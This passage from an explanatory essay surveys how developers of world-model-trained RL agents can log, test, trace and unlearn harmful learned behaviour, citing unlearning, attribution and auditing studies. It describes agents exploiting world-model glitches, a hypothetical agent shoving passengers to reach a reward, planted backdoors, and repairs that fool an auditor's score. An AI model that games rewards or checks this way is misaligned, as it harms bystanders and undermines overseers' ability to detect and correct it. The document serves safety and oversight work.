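Storing every latent state doesn't remove the need for old weights. The decoder trains along with the rest of the model, so the final decoder has learned to turn the final model's latent states into images. It may incorrectly decode latent states from the first day of training.

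Dreamer 4 avoids nearly all of this. Hafner and colleagues freeze its main network during imagination training and update only the small parts that choose actions and estimate future reward, so one copy of the frozen weights works for every rollout. The starting contexts are already in the fixed dataset. At four bytes per action, an hour of imagined play takes about 0.3 megabytes to store as actions, compared with about 1.2 gigabytes as latent states. Rebuilding that hour takes roughly an hour on one graphics processor, since the model generates 21 frames a second.

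Training the whole network during this phase reportedly gives small additional gains but takes more compute. A team that did this would also lose the ability to rebuild its rollouts with little compute, a loss that no benchmark measures.

### Reading the record

If developers log all of an agent's generated experience, they have a fixed dataset that they can screen slowly and more than once. DreamerV3 still generates too many states to decode them all into images, so screening the full log would require a classifier that reads latent states, which has the weaknesses described above.

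Developers who read the log after training may know what to look for, which is an advantage over every earlier check. Suppose tests show that a finished agent shoves passengers aside to reach its train. The developers may not have thought to screen for shoving before training, but they can now search the log for rollouts in which the agent touches a person and receives a reward soon afterwards. This search requires the log to include rewards, which take little space. Because a learned network predicts the rewards, they are also worth checking for errors.

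Reviewing transcripts of a language model's training is an easier version of the same job. A transcript of a model solving a programming problem or using a search tool is already text, so people or another model can read it without a decoder or old weights. Experience with these transcripts transfers only partly to generated worlds. It transfers best when a second language model plays the environment, as with the imaginary customer database mentioned earlier, because the transcript then contains the whole world that the agent saw. In an image-based world, a transcript of the agent's instructions and actions leaves out the scenery, the physics and everyone else in the scene.

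### Testing the agent in places it has not seen

The usual behaviour test puts the agent in an environment it never encountered in training. For Dreamer 4, each test episode took place in a newly generated Minecraft world. If some dangerous behaviour never appears in 1,000 episodes, developers can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 0.3% of them. That is reassuring for a game, but a robot that runs ten thousand times a day could still show the behaviour up to about 30 times a day.

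The test environment should also be independent of the world model. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained in imagination can keep the model's biases after it stops using the model, and that a simulated evaluation is more useful when the simulator is more independent of the system under test. An agent that has learned to exploit a glitch, such as walls that finish themselves, would score well in any test inside the world model that has the glitch. Minecraft agents can be tested in the real game. After SIMA 2 improved itself in Genie 3 worlds, it was tested in other Genie 3 worlds, which could show whether its skills carried over to new scenery but couldn't expose errors common to all of the generator's worlds.

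Behaviour tests show what an agent does but usually not why. The agent that shoves passengers may have learned to do this from an imagined rollout, from recorded human play, or from a badly designed reward. Good performance in an environment doesn't mean that the agent trained there. In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find their way through small grid worlds, a simulated home and 3D mazes, then retrained them from scratch with one environment left out. The retrained agents did almost as well in the missing environment as the original agents, because the skills of avoiding obstacles and heading for the target carried over.

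Comparing an agent with another that differs in only one respect can narrow down the cause of a behavior. Comparing the Dreamer 4 policies from before and after imagination training shows what that phase added as a whole, but not which rollouts were responsible.

### Tracing a behaviour to particular rollouts

Data attribution tries to answer that narrower question. Its ideal measure is leave-one-out influence, the difference between the agent as trained and the agent that the same training would have produced without a given item. Computing this directly means one complete training run per item, so researchers approximate it. A common approximation for a single update is

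influence ≈ η (g_b · g_z),

where g_z is the gradient of item z (the change to the weights that learning from it calls for), g_b is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the behaviour more likely, and η is the size of the update. If the two directions agree, the item pushed the agent toward the behaviour.

This works tolerably well when the dataset is fixed. In reinforcement learning, an item also affects what the agent does next and therefore what it learns from later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes two "what if" questions that have the same answer for a fixed dataset but different answers when the learner shapes its own data. For DreamerV3, the first question is how the agent would differ if a rollout had been missing from its update but every later batch had stayed the same. The second is how it would differ if the rollout had been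 missing and training had continued naturally from that point, with a slightly different policy playing different games and imagining different rollouts. The approximation above addresses only the first question, but a developer who wants to know whether the screen should have removed the rollout needs the answer to the second.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu and Wu, 2025) studies PPO, a widely used algorithm that repeatedly collects a batch of experience and learns from it. The paper explains each version of the agent by scoring the influence of the records in its recent batch. It also uses these scores to filter records out of a batch before the agent learns from it, to improve learning rather than safety. The method can't identify a rollout from an early batch that led the agent to go wrong later. *RL-IF* (2026) extends the leave-one-out idea across several rounds of training, so that an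 item can get credit or blame for its effect on later data.

The best evidence on whether the scores are meaningful is discouraging. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) and tested whether attribution methods could find the training steps responsible. A control that ranked steps only by the size of their gradient, with no information about the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance and matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three training runs.

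A method that appears to detect the cause of a behaviour may mostly be detecting large updates. Suppose the behaviour's direction is (1, 0), and each rollout's score is the dot product of its gradient with that direction. A gradient of (2, 0) points entirely toward the behaviour and scores 2. A gradient of (3, 4) points mostly elsewhere but scores 3 because it is larger.

Nautiyal found another confound late in training, once the behaviour had saturated. At that point, a response's fluency was at least as good as any of the gradient methods at predicting whether the response showed the behaviour. After he controlled for fluency, the results for individual rollouts varied between training runs, and even when he resampled the responses. He concludes that a single run isn't enough to determine which rollouts taught the behaviour. The study is by one independent researcher and covers one small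 language model, but the cause of the behaviour was known, unlike in most applications.

Even if these figures carried over to DreamerV3, they would not be much help. If 1,000 of the 3.1 million updates taught the agent something bad, 10,000 updates picked at random would include about three of them. A method 4.5 times as successful as chance would find about 14 in the same number of picks. Rebuilding the 10,000 updates it picked and classifying their images with LlavaGuard would take about 7,100 GPU-hours, compared with 214 for the original training run.

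### Going back to an earlier version

If developers know when the trouble started, the simplest repair is to go back to a copy of the agent from before that point and retrain from there. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) describes an equivalent method for a single session of a language-model agent that has read something it should forget. The session would have been the same without that item until the item appeared, so the system keeps everything before that point and reruns only the rest. The method needs an observation log, saved checkpoints and snapshots of the environment.

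How much training the developers have to repeat also depends on how early the flagged item appeared. If it entered DreamerV3's training run after one million updates, they have to repeat 2.1 million updates, which takes about six days. If they can't tell when it appeared, they have to restart from the beginning.

A natural point to return to in Dreamer 4 is the policy from before imagination training, which learned only from recordings, all of which developers can screen. Returning to it would remove everything the agent learned in imagination, including its gains on the harder items.

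Retraining without the flagged experience works differently for generated worlds than for a fixed dataset. LAION could delete the bad links from its dataset and publish the rest. In an imagined run, omitting the first flagged rollout changes the policy slightly, which changes the rollouts the agent imagines from then on. The other flagged rollouts may never recur, and new ones that nobody has inspected take their place. The developers can still carry over a better screen to the new run. If a glitch in the world model caused the problem, they also have to correct the model, or the new policy will probably find the same glitch.

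Retraining also doesn't ensure that the agent loses an ability, as Ye and colleagues' missing environment shows. The agent may acquire the ability by generalising from material that the screen approved.

### Teaching an agent to forget

Unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of particular experience from a trained agent without repeating the training. It takes much less compute than retraining, but researchers disagree about what counts as success. The conventional aim is an agent that behaves as if it had never seen the material. Ye and colleagues instead define forgetting an environment as performing badly in it, so an agent that performs well in an environment it has never seen would not count as having forgotten it.

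They propose two methods. In one, the agent wanders at random through the environment it is to forget, and then trains on what it saw with the loss

L = E[ max |Q′(s)| ] over states in that environment + E[ max |Q′(s) − Q(s)| ] over states elsewhere.

Q(s) contains the values the original agent assigns to its actions in state s, and Q′(s) is the same for the new agent. The left term pushes all the values in the unwanted environment toward zero. With all actions valued about equally, the agent moves more or less at random. The right term keeps the values in other environments where they were. The other method, environment poisoning, changes how the unwanted environment responds to actions, for instance by adding false obstacles, and lets the agent learn there until its old habits no longer work.

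In the grid world, the first method raised the average number of steps that the agent needed in the unwanted environment from 19.34 to 55.8, with little change in the other environments. Forgetting one environment out of 20 took 18.8 seconds with this method, 20.2 seconds with poisoning and 198.6 seconds with retraining. To verify the result, the researchers used a search to try to reconstruct an environment's map from the agent's behaviour in it. The search recovered 50% of the map before unlearning and 20% afterwards.

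A test on simulated aircraft landings is more worrying. After unlearning by either method, the aircraft had three times as many collisions with obstacles. An agent that developers have trained to be incompetent somewhere is dangerous if it ever goes there. For a developer worried about what an agent may do around people, making it clumsy in crowded places is no solution. Unlearning in this sense suits privacy, the purpose Ye and colleagues had in mind, better than it suits safety. (Environment poisoning also amounts to training an agent on false physics deliberately.)

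In *TrajDeleter*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2024) pursued the conventional goal for agents trained on fixed datasets. Their method spends 8,000 training steps lowering the agent's estimated values along the unwanted recordings while keeping them high on the rest. It then spends 2,000 steps moving the values on the remaining data back toward those of the original agent. The method takes about 1.5% as long as retraining, which requires a million steps.

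The researchers also built an auditor to test whether a recording still influences an agent. It makes five copies of the original agent, trains each a little further, and compares the rewards they predict along the recording with those the repaired agent predicts. If the predictions are similar, the auditor flags the recording as still influencing the repaired agent. On agents whose training data the researchers knew, 98.9% of its positive verdicts were correct, and it identified 80.3% of the recordings the agents had learned from.

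The table gives the share of deleted recordings that the auditor still recognised after each repair. The researchers deleted 1% of each dataset, and the figures are averages over six learning algorithms on three simulated robots.

| Repair | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| More training on the remaining data | 74.4% | 52.8% | 62.4% |
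| More training, with random rewards for the deleted recordings | 61.4% | 36.6% | 49.2% |
| TrajDeleter | 6.8% | 0.3% | 8.6% |

The auditor detects roughly 75% to 82% of undeleted recordings, so the second row shows almost no forgetting on Hopper. Continuing to train on clean data for a while mostly leaves the old influence in place. TrajDeleter did far better, and its agents' scores in the simulated tasks were within about 2% of the retrained agents' scores. It failed on one of the six algorithms, where the auditor still detected 40% to 61% of the deleted recordings on two of the robots.

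There is reason for caution about the last row. For several algorithms the auditor recognised none of the deleted recordings after TrajDeleter but a few percent after full retraining. The retrained agent had never seen those recordings, so the lower figure can't mean that TrajDeleter removed them more thoroughly. The likely explanation is that TrajDeleter lowers the agent's expected rewards along the deleted recordings, and the auditor bases its judgement on those same expected rewards. Cao and colleagues had the same difficulty when pushing a generator's hidden state lowered the suspicion score but left the images harmful. A convincing check would measure something that the repair didn't directly change, such as what the agent does in similar situations. Gong and colleagues also note that it's uncertain whether approximate methods like theirs satisfy legal requirements to delete data.

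Exact unlearning would settle that question. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) presents a learning algorithm that can delete one user's data and leave a result statistically indistinguishable from training without that user. On average, deletion takes a fraction ρ√(ln T) of the computation needed to retrain, where T is the number of episodes and ρ limits how much one user's data can change the outcome. With a million episodes and ρ = 0.01, that is about 4%. A smaller ρ reduces the computation needed for deletion but makes learning less efficient, because one term in the bound on lost reward grows in proportion to 1/ρ. Developers have to choose the algorithm before training starts, and it is designed only for problems small enough to list every state in a table. An agent that sees Minecraft through a camera has far too many possible states for that.

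### Several places to forget from

Modern agents have several parts, each of which may hold some of what developers want to remove. *VLA-Forget* (2026) makes this point about robot policies that combine vision, language and action. Removing the visual trigger for an unwanted behaviour may leave the habit of acting that way intact, and editing the language part may leave a harmful visual shortcut. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) notes that methods for stopping a language model from stating certain information don't necessarily stop an agent from carrying out the corresponding sequence of steps. Its proposed method mixes the unwanted sequences into training with penalised rewards, and calculates their effect separately so that the penalties don't distort what the agent learns from other tasks.

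*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) starts with a fault that developers have already seen a robot repeat and changes the weights associated with that fault, so nobody has to step in each time the robot runs. This doesn't require finding the experience that caused the fault, which is a considerable advantage because tracing faults to experiences is unreliable.

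If an agent was trained in imagination, its world model can be screened too. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), DreamerV3 agents learned four tasks, and their policies always forgot one of them. The researchers froze the world model and tried to reteach the policy the lost task using only imagined data. DreamerV3's ordinary learning rule failed in all three attempts. Imitation learning worked with the same frozen model and imagined data, so the knowledge was still in the world model after the policy had lost it.

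That helped the researchers, who wanted to recover the skill. For a developer who wants to remove a skill, it means that the world model may still contain what is needed to restore it after the policy is repaired. The failure of the ordinary rule suggests that further training wouldn't necessarily restore the skill by accident, but the evidence is limited to three attempts on one set of tasks.

*ADE* (2026) is an early attempt to remove material from the world model as well. It calculates the correction directly from summary statistics, without further training or the original data. Similarly, someone who has kept the total and count of a list of numbers can remove one number from the average exactly, even after throwing the list away. Developers must save the summary statistics during pretraining, just as they must save a log of rollouts while training is under way. The tests use simulated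 robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper) and cover planted backdoors and changes to the physics.
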